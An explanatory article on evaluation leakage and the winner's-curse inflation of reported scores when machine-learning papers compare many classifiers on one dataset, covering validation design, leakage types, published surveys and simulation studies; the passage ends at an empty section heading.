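# Evaluation leakage in papers that compare many classifiers on one dataset

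## What does a fair comparison of classifiers require?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as scans that show a disease and scans that do not. In many machine-learning papers, researchers train a dozen or more classifiers on one dataset, score them all on a part held back from training, and report the best score. Evaluation leakage occurs when information from the held-back part influences a classifier or the choice of which result to report. It usually makes the score too high, and it can cause the wrong classifier to rank first.

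### Classifiers and their scores

*Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2017) defines a classifier as a function from an object's measurements, called features, to a class label. For a scan, the features may be the brightness of each pixel. A learning algorithm fits the function to examples whose labels people already know, in the hope that it will also label new cases correctly. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of cases that the classifier labels correctly.

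Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 950 of 1,000 scans are healthy, a program that labels every scan "healthy" is 95% accurate but misses every diseased one. Partly for this reason, medical papers often report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Most classifiers give each case a number, such as an estimated probability of disease, and the AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher number than a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The program that labels every scan "healthy" has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, however unbalanced the classes are.

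Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, so someone must choose them before it starts. Examples are the learning rate of a neural network (how far each correction moves its internal weights) and the number of trees in a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees). Training also involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices so that others can repeat the run.

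A neural network goes through its training data many times, and each complete pass is an epoch. The network after epoch 12 is in effect a different classifier from the network after epoch 40. Training for too many epochs can fit the network to peculiarities of its training examples, so researchers often use early stopping. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes this as monitoring performance on a separate validation set and stopping when that performance no longer improves. Each combination of classifier, settings, seed and stopping point is one candidate, and a single paper can easily score hundreds.

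### Training, validation and test sets

A classifier adapts to its training examples, so its score on them is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. The standard design therefore divides the data into a training set to fit the models, a validation set to choose among them, and a test set to score the chosen model once. Validation and test data look alike, and programmers often pass them to the same software functions. But Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) stress in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* that the two serve different purposes, because data that a researcher has used to make decisions can no longer provide an independent evaluation.

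*Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), lists which decisions each part of the data may inform. Researchers may use validation data to choose hyperparameters, the type of model, the stopping point and the threshold above which a score counts as a positive diagnosis. They may use the test set only to compute the final metrics, and nothing they see there may change the system. The tutorial counts any subset that determines when a network stops training as development data, whatever it is called.

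When data are scarce, splitting them into three sets leaves little in each, so researchers commonly use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation of 1,000 scans, the researcher divides the data into five parts of 200, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. The average score then draws on all 1,000 scans. If the researcher also uses these averages to pick the best classifier, they are validation scores, and a fair estimate of its performance needs either fresh data or nested cross-validation, which repeats every choice using only the training data in each round.

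### An invented paper with no validation set

A hypothetical paper compares twenty neural networks of different designs on 1,000 scans, one per patient. Half the patients have a disease. The researchers split the scans at random into 800 for training and 200 for testing, with no validation set. They train each network for 50 epochs, with one seed and with hyperparameters from earlier publications. After every epoch they score the network on the test scans, and for each network they keep the epoch with the highest test accuracy. The results table lists all twenty scores, and the abstract reports the highest, 180 correct out of 200, as "90% accuracy".

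The split does no harm, and neither does the fitting of the weights, which uses only the 800 training scans. The leakage comes from using test scores to choose both the stopping epoch and the best network. For each of the twenty networks, the paper computes a test score after each of fifty epochs and keeps the highest. It then compares these twenty scores to pick the best network. The abstract presents that network's score as an estimate of how it would perform on new patients, but the score is the largest of 1,000 computed on the same 200 scans.

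Researchers often make further decisions that their papers don't report. Baygin and colleagues point out that each look at test performance can influence the next choice of model, feature set or threshold. A researcher who sees one network lagging may change its learning rate or try another seed and run it again, without reporting it in the methods section. This can happen even if no test scan enters the training set.

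A simple fix is to set aside 160 of the 800 training scans as a validation set, use them to choose each network's epoch and the winning network, and only then run the networks on the 200 test scans. The paper could still report test scores for all twenty networks, as long as the winner was named before testing. This would reduce the training data by a fifth.

Published work contains the same fault. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) examined papers on metric learning, in which networks learn to place similar images close together. Most of the papers used no validation set. Their authors checked test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the best value. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) discusses a paper on gesture recognition for rescue drones whose authors state that they kept the weights with "the highest test accuracy". Their openness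 suggests they saw nothing wrong with this.

### Selection, overlap and preprocessing

The fault in the invented paper is selection leakage, which is the use of test scores to choose a model, a setting, a seed or a stopping point. It has several names in the literature, including "multi-test leakage" (Yang and colleagues) and "test-set erosion" (Baygin and colleagues).

Overlap leakage arises when the same patient, or copies of the same image, appear in both training and test data. Suppose the 1,000 scans had come from 500 patients, two from each, and were still split at random by scan. About 160 of the 200 test scans would then have a companion from the same patient in the training set. A network could score well by recognizing the patient's anatomy or the scanner's settings, without learning much about the disease. Splitting by patient would prevent this; adding a validation set would not.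 Rotated or mirrored copies of an image, often used to enlarge a training set, must likewise stay on the same side of the split as the original. Whether shared patients are a fault depends on the claim. Baygin and colleagues accept a split by record for personalized prediction, where the system will be used on patients already in its training data, but not for the diagnosis of new patients.

The remaining route for leakage is preprocessing, the steps researchers apply to data before training, such as rescaling brightness, filling in missing values or discarding uninformative features. If they fit these steps to all 1,000 scans, the 200 test scans influence the training data. The effect varies a great deal. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran controlled experiments on 2,047 datasets of tabular data (rows and columns, no images) and found that fitting steps like rescaling to all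 the data raised the AUC by less than 0.005, whereas selection on test scores had a much larger effect.

Choosing features is more dangerous than rescaling because it uses the labels. Yang and colleagues show this with 200 cases, 10,000 random features and randomly assigned labels, so no classifier should do better than about 50%. Their program picks the 25 features most strongly associated with the labels across all 200 cases, then splits the data, trains a classifier and reports an accuracy of 76%. Accuracy is inflated more when there are fewer cases. A teaching example by Baygin and colleagues, with 60 random labels, reaches 93.3%, but falls to 51.7% when features are selected using only the training data.

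Yang and colleagues also estimated how common these faults are. They wrote a program that traces how data flow through code, and ran it on 107,603 public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) from the code-sharing site GitHub. It flagged selection leakage in 18.5% of them, preprocessing leakage in 12.3% and overlap leakage in 6.5%. The program probably misses many cases of selection leakage, since in a random sample of 100 notebooks the researchers found 32 cases by hand and the program found 19. Some of its warnings may also be false, because an author can keep a separate test set outside the notebook. These rates are for notebooks rather than papers, and many of the notebooks are coursework, although the program also flagged at least one form of leakage in 16.2% of tutorials.

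### Kapoor and Narayanan's survey

The broadest evidence of leakage in published science comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, who collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. Citations of this survey give different totals because it exists in several versions. The preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), counts 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), counts 294, also in 17 fields. The latest version, Princeton University's online list *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, dates from May 2024 and counts 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews.

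The number of affected papers fell from 329 to 294 even though the number of reviews rose from 20 to 22, probably because of corrections to two entries. The preprint listed all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer-security review as affected, while the online list has 16 and 22, a difference of 54 papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings:

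- **No clean separation of training and test data.** This covers having no test set at all, preprocessing both sets together, selecting features on both, and duplicates.
- **Illegitimate features.** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it.
- **A test set that does not match the scientific claim.** The test data may predate the training data, come from the same patients, or be a biased sample, as when an autism study left out the borderline cases.

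This scheme has no separate type for choosing an epoch or a classifier by its test score. The practice fits best under the first heading, which requires separation during modelling and evaluation too, but the survey doesn't count it separately. The 648 papers are therefore good evidence that leakage is widespread, but weak evidence about the particular fault in the invented paper. In addition, 156 of the 648 come from a single review in law, for faults such as illegitimate features and the use of later data to predict earlier events.

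The total also doesn't show what share of all papers is affected. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that documented failures, so fields with a clean record would not show up. They call their count a lower bound, because terminology differs between fields and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. In the essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they go further and suspect it is "a vast underestimate". That seems plausible for the number of affected papers.

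Their own case study is more relevant to comparing classifiers. They examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that came with complete code and data, and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One of these papers filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and used the outcome as one of the variables for doing so. Over 95% of the test values were missing, so the models were tested mostly on filled-in data that contained information about the outcome. The paper's random forest had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.69 to 0.90 for three logistic regressions. With the error corrected, the random forest's AUC fell to 0.64, below the 0.68 of one of the logistic regressions. The leak had raised the scores of all four models, but by different amounts, which made the ranking wrong.

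### Unequal budgets

A ranking can also mislead when no test data leak. Suppose the researchers in the invented paper do set aside validation scans, and score each network on the test set only after making every choice. But one of the twenty networks is their own design, and they try 200 combinations of hyperparameters for it while running the other nineteen on default settings. If their design scores highest, its accuracy should be about the same on new patients from the same source. The result does not show that the design is better, since several of the other networks might have gained as much from 200 trials.

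Tuning some classifiers more than others makes a comparison unfair, even when the test set is handled carefully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn from trial and reward, warns that such a comparison measures "tuning effort as much as algorithm quality". Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, recommend giving all methods identical configuration budgets, and giving the baseline, the established method that a new one has to beat, the same attention as the new one. The settings themselves can differ, because a learning rate that suits one network can ruin another. For this reason, the textbook asks that each method get a comparable opportunity to perform well.

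Training time is part of the budget too. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), a study of models for physical simulation, distinguishes runs that ended because they had stopped improving from runs that reached the time limit while their error was still falling. When a run is cut off this way, its score depends on the limit, and longer training might reverse the ranking.

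The two faults can occur together, as *Winning by Peeking* (2026) reports for comparisons of automated machine-learning tools. When they do, they reinforce each other. If the 200 trials in the invented paper were scored on the test set, the paper's own design would have 200 chances at a lucky score for each chance a rival had.

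## Why does the best of many scores overstate the truth?

A classifier's score on a test set is partly luck, because a different sample of patients would have given a slightly different score. This luck averages out to zero for a classifier chosen in advance, but not for the winner of a comparison, because a classifier is more likely to win when its luck is good.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate this with programs that guess the outcome of 20 tosses of a fair coin. Every program has a true accuracy of 50%. A given program has a 0.0002 chance of guessing at least 18 tosses correctly, so a single program that did so would look impressive. But if 1,000 independent programs enter a competition, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. The organizers could then announce a classifier that predicts coin tosses with 90% accuracy, even though no test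 data leaked into training.

### The noise in one score

Suppose a classifier labels a share p of all patients correctly. This is its true accuracy, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher tests it on a random sample of n patients. Each patient counts as 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, which gives a variance of p(1 − p) per patient. Averaging over n independent patients divides the variance by n, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the truth:

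σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The invented paper had 200 test scans. If a network's true accuracy is 85%, the standard deviation σ of its score is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 2.5 percentage points. In roughly two samples out of three, its score will be between 82.5% and 87.5%. With 5,000 test scans, σ falls to 0.5 points.

### The best of K scores

Suppose that K classifiers have the same true accuracy p and, for now, that their errors are independent. With a few hundred test cases, each score is well approximated by p + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The classifier with the largest Z wins, so the expected winning score is p + m_K·σ, where m_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The winner's true accuracy is still p, so the expected inflation is m_K·σ.

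The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. For two draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected average is zero, and *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selection bias in randomized experiments, derives that half the expected distance is 1/√π, or 0.56. Picking the better of two equally good networks on 200 scans therefore adds 1.4 points to the expected score.

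For larger K there is no such neat formula, but m_K is at most √(2 ln K). For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest draw cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of t times each draw. Each term in that sum has expected value exp(t²/2), so the sum has expected value K·exp(t²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, exp(t·m_K) cannot exceed this value either. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives m_K ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K).

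This is the source of the common approximation that the inflation is about σ√(2 ln K). It shows how inflation grows with K, but it is too high for the number of classifiers in a typical paper. For K = 20 it gives 2.45σ, while the exact value is 1.87σ, which follows from a table in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026). The table below applies the exact values to classifiers with a true accuracy of 85%. Its columns for correlated errors use a formula derived later.

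| Candidates (K) | m_K | √(2 ln K) | Inflation in points, n = 200, independent | n = 200, correlation 0.75 | n = 5,000, independent | n = 5,000, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

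Suppose the researchers in the invented paper score each of the twenty networks only once, after its last epoch, and all twenty have a true accuracy of 85%. If the networks' errors are independent, the expected best score is 89.7%, which is close to the 90% accuracy reported in the abstract. The researchers in fact also picked the epoch, so they chose among 1,000 scores. The last row gives 8.2 points of inflation for 1,000 independent scores, but a network changes little from one epoch to the next, so choosing the epoch would add much less inflation than that row suggests.

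The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises it by about three quarters, while cutting the test set to a quarter of its size doubles it. These figures apply when the researchers fixed their candidates before seeing any test scores. If they use the scores to design the next candidate, the inflation can grow faster.

An inflated best score also makes it harder to recognize a better classifier. Møllersen and Holsbø consider 1,000 independent classifiers, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and 3,000 test cases. The expected best score is 91.7%. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.1% is better than all of them but has only a 10% chance of reaching that score.

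For AUC, the size of the smaller class can matter more than the size of the test set. In another simulation, Møllersen and Holsbø kept 3,000 test cases but made only 51 of them positive, to match the proportion in a public contest on detecting melanoma. With 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true AUC of 0.90, the best one scored 0.956 on average.

### Why shared test cases reduce the inflation

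The classifiers in a paper are usually tested on the same cases, so their errors are not independent. If the 200 scans happen to be easy, all twenty scores rise together, and this shared luck does not move one network ahead of another in the ranking.

To see the size of the effect, split each network's luck into a common part C and a part of its own, E, all of them independent standard normal draws:

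Z = √ρ·C + √(1 − ρ)·E

Each Z still has a variance of 1, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Since C is the same for every network, the winner is the one with the largest E. The expected value of C is zero, and the expected value of the largest E is m_K. The inflation is therefore

m_K·σ·√(1 − ρ)

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to derive results for equally correlated draws from results for independent ones. When ρ = 0.75, √(1 − ρ) is one half, so the inflation in the running example falls from 4.7 points to 2.4. With 5,000 scans, it falls from 0.9 points to 0.5.

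A realistic value of ρ may be somewhat lower than 0.75. For two classifiers scored on the same test set, ρ is the correlation between their case-by-case results, each marked right or wrong. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas the figure would have been 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this implies a correlation of about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for twenty networks that an automated design search tried on a different image collection. With ρ at 0.6, the inflation in the running example would be 3.0 points.

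The formula agrees well with Møllersen and Holsbø's simulations of 1,000 classifiers on 3,000 test cases. With independent errors, it predicts an inflation of 1.8 points, and the simulations gave 1.7. With a correlation of 0.36, both gave 1.4. Møllersen and Holsbø based the 0.36 on the ImageNet study, but their own equation gives 0.59 for the same data, which would lower the inflation to about 1.1 points.

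Correlation between the scores reduces the average inflation, but the luck they share still affects any single paper. With ρ = 0.75 and 200 scans, this shared luck has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so an easy test set can raise every score in the results table by that much, and a hard one can lower them by the same amount.

Giving each candidate its own test cases would remove the correlation, but it is a poor use of limited data. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of a language model on exam questions, with a budget of 64 questions. When all eight answered the same 64, the best score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each answered its own eight questions, the gap was 18.9 points. Cutting the number of questions per configuration to an eighth would make the noise in each score 2.8 times as large. Most of the remaining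 difference arises because the configurations no longer face the same mix of easy and hard questions.

The bell curve can be a poor model of the noise when test sets are very small or scores are close to 100%. Viakhirev and colleagues therefore also proved a limit that holds for noise of any shape, as long as no two classifiers' errors are negatively correlated. The inflation is at most (K − 1)/K times the square root of the summed variances of the scores. In the running example this comes to 10.7 points, more than twice the figure for independent normal errors. They found that the inflation in real comparisons on shared test cases stays well below the limit.

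### When some classifiers really are better

So far all the candidates have been equally good, which inflates the best score most for a given amount of noise. At the other extreme, if one network is 20 points better than the rest, it will win whatever its luck, and its score will be right on average. Weak classifiers that have no chance of winning add nothing to the inflation, however many a paper includes.

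Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the cases in between. Let V be the variance of the noise and λ the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences. If both the true accuracies and the noise follow bell curves, the winner's expected lead over the average is m_K times the standard deviation of the scores. On average, a share λ of that lead is real and the rest is luck, so the inflation is m_K·√(V(1 − λ)). When all the candidates are equally good, λ is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

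Suppose the twenty networks have true accuracies that vary around 85% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With 200 shared scans and ρ = 0.75, the noise that differs between networks has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and λ is 0.8. The winner then scores about 5.3 points above the average network. About 4.2 points of that lead are real and 1.1 are inflation, compared with 2.4 points of inflation when the networks were equally good. With 5,000 scans, the inflation would be less than 0.1 points.

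The results table shows only the scores, and a spread of several points among twenty networks can come from real differences, noise or both. The formula needs an estimate of λ, but a paper with one split and one seed per network provides little information for estimating it.

### Tests on data with nothing to learn

Researchers can check the effect directly on data whose features have no connection with the labels, where any success is luck.

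Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used artificial data that imitated studies of gene activity, which often have thousands of measurements but only a few dozen patients. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples (20 per class) and 6,000 meaningless features, and tuned two kinds of classifier on each. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class with the closest average profile, after moving the class averages towards each other by an adjustable amount. The support vector machine, which had two adjustable settings, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes.

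For each dataset, Varma and Simon used flat cross-validation. They kept the settings with the lowest cross-validated error and used that error as the estimate for the finished classifier. The estimates averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, but both classifiers were wrong 50% of the time on 20,000 new samples. With nested cross-validation, the average estimate for shrunken centroids was 54.2%, which is slightly too high.

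Individual datasets could be much more misleading. For shrunken centroids, the estimated error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For the support vector machine, the share was 38% according to the paper's abstract but 22.2% according to its table of results. The table is more likely to be right, because the support vector machine had the smaller average bias.

Selection does not explain all of these extreme cases. A classifier guessing at random on 40 new samples would have an error below 30% only about 0.3% of the time, and the best of ten independent guessers would do so about 3% of the time. Cross-validated errors vary more because each sample also helps train the classifiers that label the others. The averages are better evidence of selection bias, since extra variation alone would not lower them below 50%.

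Varma and Simon also give an argument that does not assume a bell curve. Suppose K settings are equally good, and their error estimates are independent and each as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that the lowest estimate is below the true error is then 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 97% for five settings.

### Shuffled labels and the right baseline

Artificial features lack the structure of real measurements, in which many genes rise and fall together. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, kept real gene measurements and shuffled the labels instead. They ran 124 variants of ten common classification methods on both a colon cancer dataset with 62 tissue samples and a prostate cancer dataset with 102, and scored each variant with five-fold cross-validation. The variants differed in the number of genes, how those genes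 were selected, and other settings. The whole procedure was repeated for 20 shufflings. Across these, the lowest error among the 124 variants had a median of 31% for colon and 41% for prostate.

These figures amount to inflation of 19 and 9 points only if a useless classifier has an error of 50%. The colon data contain 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones, so a program that always answers "tumour" is wrong 35.5% of the time. The prostate data contain 52 cancer samples and 50 normal ones, so always answering "cancer" is wrong 49% of the time.

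| | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger class | 35.5% | 49% |
| Median error over all variants, shuffled labels | 43% | 52% |
| Median of the lowest error, shuffled labels | 31% | 41% |

The best variant's error is lower than the error from always choosing the larger class by 4.5 points for colon and 8 points for prostate, so colon, which had looked worse, now looks better. The 4.5 points for colon is a minimum, because no classifier can have a true error below 35.5% when the labels are meaningless. Many variants had higher errors than that because they did not always choose the larger class. The best variant's error is also lower than the median over all variants, by 12 points for colon and 11 for prostate. But the comparison with the median overstates the role of luck in the colon data, because some methods had low errors there without any selection. Shrunken centroids,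 for example, had a median error of 36%, close to what it would get by always answering "tumour".

Boulesteix and Strobl attribute most of the bias to the choice among the ten methods and only a moderate amount to the settings, but their prostate results are less clear. When the number of genes and the way of selecting them were fixed, the best of the ten methods had a median error of 46%. Choosing among 45 variants of one method, which labels a sample by its most similar neighbours, gave 43%. The number of different options researchers try probably matters more than whether they call those options methods or settings.

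They also ran all the variants on random parts of the two datasets with the true labels. Classifiers normally get worse with less training data, but the lowest error stayed at about 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate, even with 60% of the samples. Individual variants did get worse, but their scores also became noisier, so chance lowered the best error more and hid the decline. A researcher who reports only the best score may therefore see no sign that the dataset is too small.

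### Overfitting the selection criterion

Choosing by a noisy score can also lead to a worse classifier. Researchers choose settings by trying to improve a number, such as validation accuracy or cross-validated error, called the selection criterion. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that tuning can overfit this criterion, much as training can overfit the training examples.

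In one experiment, an optimization program adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its cross-validated error on each of 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases. The cross-validated error kept falling throughout. On average, the error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the program was fitting the hyperparameters to chance patterns in the 64 cases.

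The danger grows with the number of hyperparameters. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on thirteen standard datasets. The classifier labels a new case by its similarity to the training cases. One version had a single setting for how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the other had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can imitate the simpler one by making all its settings equal, so with ideal tuning it could never do worse. In practice, the simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible one did on only one. On heart disease data, the flexible version scored better on the selection criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

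Even light tuning can distort a close comparison. Cawley and Talbot tuned two hyperparameters once on all the available data, then cross-validated the classifier with those settings. On all thirteen datasets, the estimated error was lower than when they tuned separately in each round of cross-validation, by between 0.02 and 1.2 percentage points. The gap was largest on breast cancer data, where three competing classifiers differed by only 0.2 percentage points when each was tuned separately on every training set.

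The bias also varied from one classifier to another. When Cawley and Talbot tuned the three classifiers separately for every split of the data, they found no significant difference between them. They then applied a shortcut that was common at the time to one of the three, tuning it on the first five splits and using the median settings for every split. Some cases that had influenced the settings reappeared in later test sets, and that classifier came out significantly better than the other two. Leaked test cases were only part of the reason. In a further experiment with no overlap between the datasets, the shortcut still lowered the error, because median settings from five training sets were less affected by random variation in any one of them.

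## How much does choosing on the test set inflate scores?

The formulas above give the inflation for classifiers whose scores follow a known pattern. The largest set of measurements on real data comes from Roth, who ran each analysis twice on up to 2,047 tabular datasets, once correctly and once with one deliberate leak.

### Paired runs on 2,047 datasets

All the datasets have two classes, and half have fewer than about 1,900 rows. Both runs used the same five-fold split, so any difference in AUC should come from the leak. On average, using test scores to pick the best of 10 configurations (an algorithm with its settings) raised the AUC by 0.040, and using them to pick the best of 10 seeds raised it by 0.045. Choosing among algorithms this way raised it by 0.013, and using test data to decide when to stop training raised it by 0.008. Scaling all the data before splitting changed the average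 AUC by less than 0.0005.

Roth repeated some of the experiments on random subsamples of the larger datasets. The rows up to n = 2,000 are averages over the same 239 datasets, and the last two rows are averages over 152 datasets with at least 10,000 examples.

| Rows (n) | Best of 10 seeds | Best configuration | Scaling before the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.137 | +0.115 | +0.005 |
| 100 | +0.105 | +0.083 | +0.003 |
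| 200 | +0.084 | +0.068 | +0.002 |
| 500 | +0.060 | +0.049 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | +0.056 | +0.048 | +0.001 |
| 2,000 | +0.059 | +0.053 | +0.001 |
| 5,000 | +0.007 | +0.036 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | +0.005 | +0.039 | 0.000 |

Leaks that do not involve a choice can also inflate scores. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a hospital's name, with the share of positive cases in that category. Computing those shares on all rows, including the test rows, raised the AUC by 0.021. Copying test cases into the training data helped flexible classifiers most. The AUC of decision trees rose by 0.011 more than that of logistic regression with 5% duplicates, and by 0.064 more with 30%. Duplicates can therefore change the ranking of classifiers as well as raise their scores.

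Roth assigned half the datasets to a confirmation group, and the main effects were almost the same there, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a flaw in the design would affect both halves equally, and the figures for seeds, settings and algorithms all give reason to question the design.

### Choosing seeds

Roth ran two experiments on seeds, and their results differ. The first gave the 0.045 figure. The second tried up to 100 seeds on 1,965 datasets and reported the two algorithms separately. For random forests, choosing the best of 10 seeds raised the AUC by 0.016, and choosing the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. For logistic regression, the rise was zero because training reaches the same solution whatever the seed.

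Roth quotes both figures for 10 seeds, 0.016 and 0.045, without reconciling them. The smaller is more plausible. In a separate check, the AUC of a random forest typically had a standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds. The expected best of 10 draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.004 here. Scores vary more on small datasets, which could raise the average gain to 0.016, but an average of 0.045 would need a standard deviation of about 0.029, eleven times the typical one. The larger figure would make sense if the seeds in the first experiment also changed how the data were split, but Roth does not say whether they did and had not released the raw results when the paper appeared.

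Inflation from luck should also halve when the number of test cases quadruples, but the table's seed column stays at about 0.06 from 500 rows to 2,000. It then drops by 88% between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, where inflation from luck alone would fall by 37%. The set of datasets changes at that point, and the table has no figures for the 152 larger datasets at smaller sizes. Roth's conclusion that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows should therefore be checked on a fixed set of datasets.

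The best evidence on seeds for deep image classifiers comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*. Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best runs passed 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second, so almost all of a lucky seed's advantage was inflation.

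With 10,000 test images that inflation is small, about 0.23 points for the best of 10 seeds. Jordan also derived a formula for two-class problems, in which the variance between seeds is about e/(2n), where e is the network's error rate and n is the number of test cases. The derivation assumes that when, for example, 30% of the runs call an image a cat, about 30% of such images really are cats. The formula closely matched the variation in 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. In the invented paper, with an error rate of 15% and 200 test scans, it gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the best of 10 seeds would add about 3 points. This is an extrapolation, since Jordan did not test the formula on small sets of scans.

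Some seeds do produce better networks. After only 4 epochs of training, most of the variation between Jordan's runs reflected real differences in quality. Real differences were also larger when the test images were unlike the training images, as when networks trained on ImageNet photographs classified sketches. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies whether one can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer. On this measure, the best and worst of ten seeds differed by 83 points. Seeds' results on separate test data correlated at 96% in one case and 46% in another, compared with 3% for ordinary accuracy in Jordan's work. A researcher who needs this property has good reason to try several seeds, provided they use validation data to choose between them.

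### Choosing settings

The experiment behind the 0.040 used a pool of 19 configurations: nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. The leaky run drew 10 at random and kept the one with the best test score. The clean run picked one configuration at random, so the runs differ not only in the leak but also in whether they chose a model by its performance. The winner's lead over a random pick comes partly from luck and partly from being a better model, and a researcher could have gained much of the second part by choosing on validation data, without any leakage.

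Roth tries to separate the two parts by treating the seed effect as pure luck, since networks or forests that differ only in their seed should be equally good. By this estimate, luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at the median dataset size and about 10% at 10,000 rows. The 90% depends on the larger of the two seed figures. With the smaller one, 0.016, luck would account for 40% of the 0.040 gain. That 40% is probably too low, because two forests with different seeds make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance than those of a forest and a logistic regression.

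Another of Roth's results suggests that the real advantage is substantial. In the main experiment, the gain had almost no correlation with the logarithm of dataset size (−0.04). Inflation should shrink as test sets grow, but a real difference between a forest and a logistic regression doesn't have to.

The baseline also has a problem. When the leaky run had only one configuration to choose from, both runs were picking at random, so the average difference should have been zero, but it was −0.021. Roth suggests that this is noise, but over 2,047 datasets it is about 25 standard errors from zero. The two runs must have differed in some other way that lowered the leaky scores. If the same offset applied with 10 configurations, the combined effect of luck and real improvement would be 0.061. The 0.040 is therefore a rough measure of how much choosing on the test set raises a researcher's reported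 AUC, and it should not be subtracted from a published AUC as a correction.

*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Buturović, 2026) comes closer to measuring inflation itself. Buturović tuned networks on chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia and on photographs of skin lesions, with 50 trials in each search, then compared the winning configuration's validation AUC with its AUC on a large separate test set (21,348 images for the X-rays). Because both AUCs come from the same configuration, the improvement from choosing a better configuration does not count as inflation.

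One version of the search scored every trial on the same fifth of the available images, and another used five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation reduced the average gap between validation and test AUC by 0.116 with 100 X-rays, 0.030 with 300, 0.018 with 1,000 and 0.012 with 3,000. Buturović averaged the absolute gaps, so the average gap with a single validation set must have been at least as large as these reductions. Results were similar for skin lesions. The winners' true performance was much the same under both methods, so the choice of method mainly affected how far the validation scores would have misled the researcher.

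These were validation scores, which nobody should report as final results. Test scores would be misleading in the same way if the test set were used to make the same 50 choices. The gaps reflect more than inflation, because some validation scores were too low and because Buturović retrained each winner on all the available images before testing it.

### Choosing among algorithms

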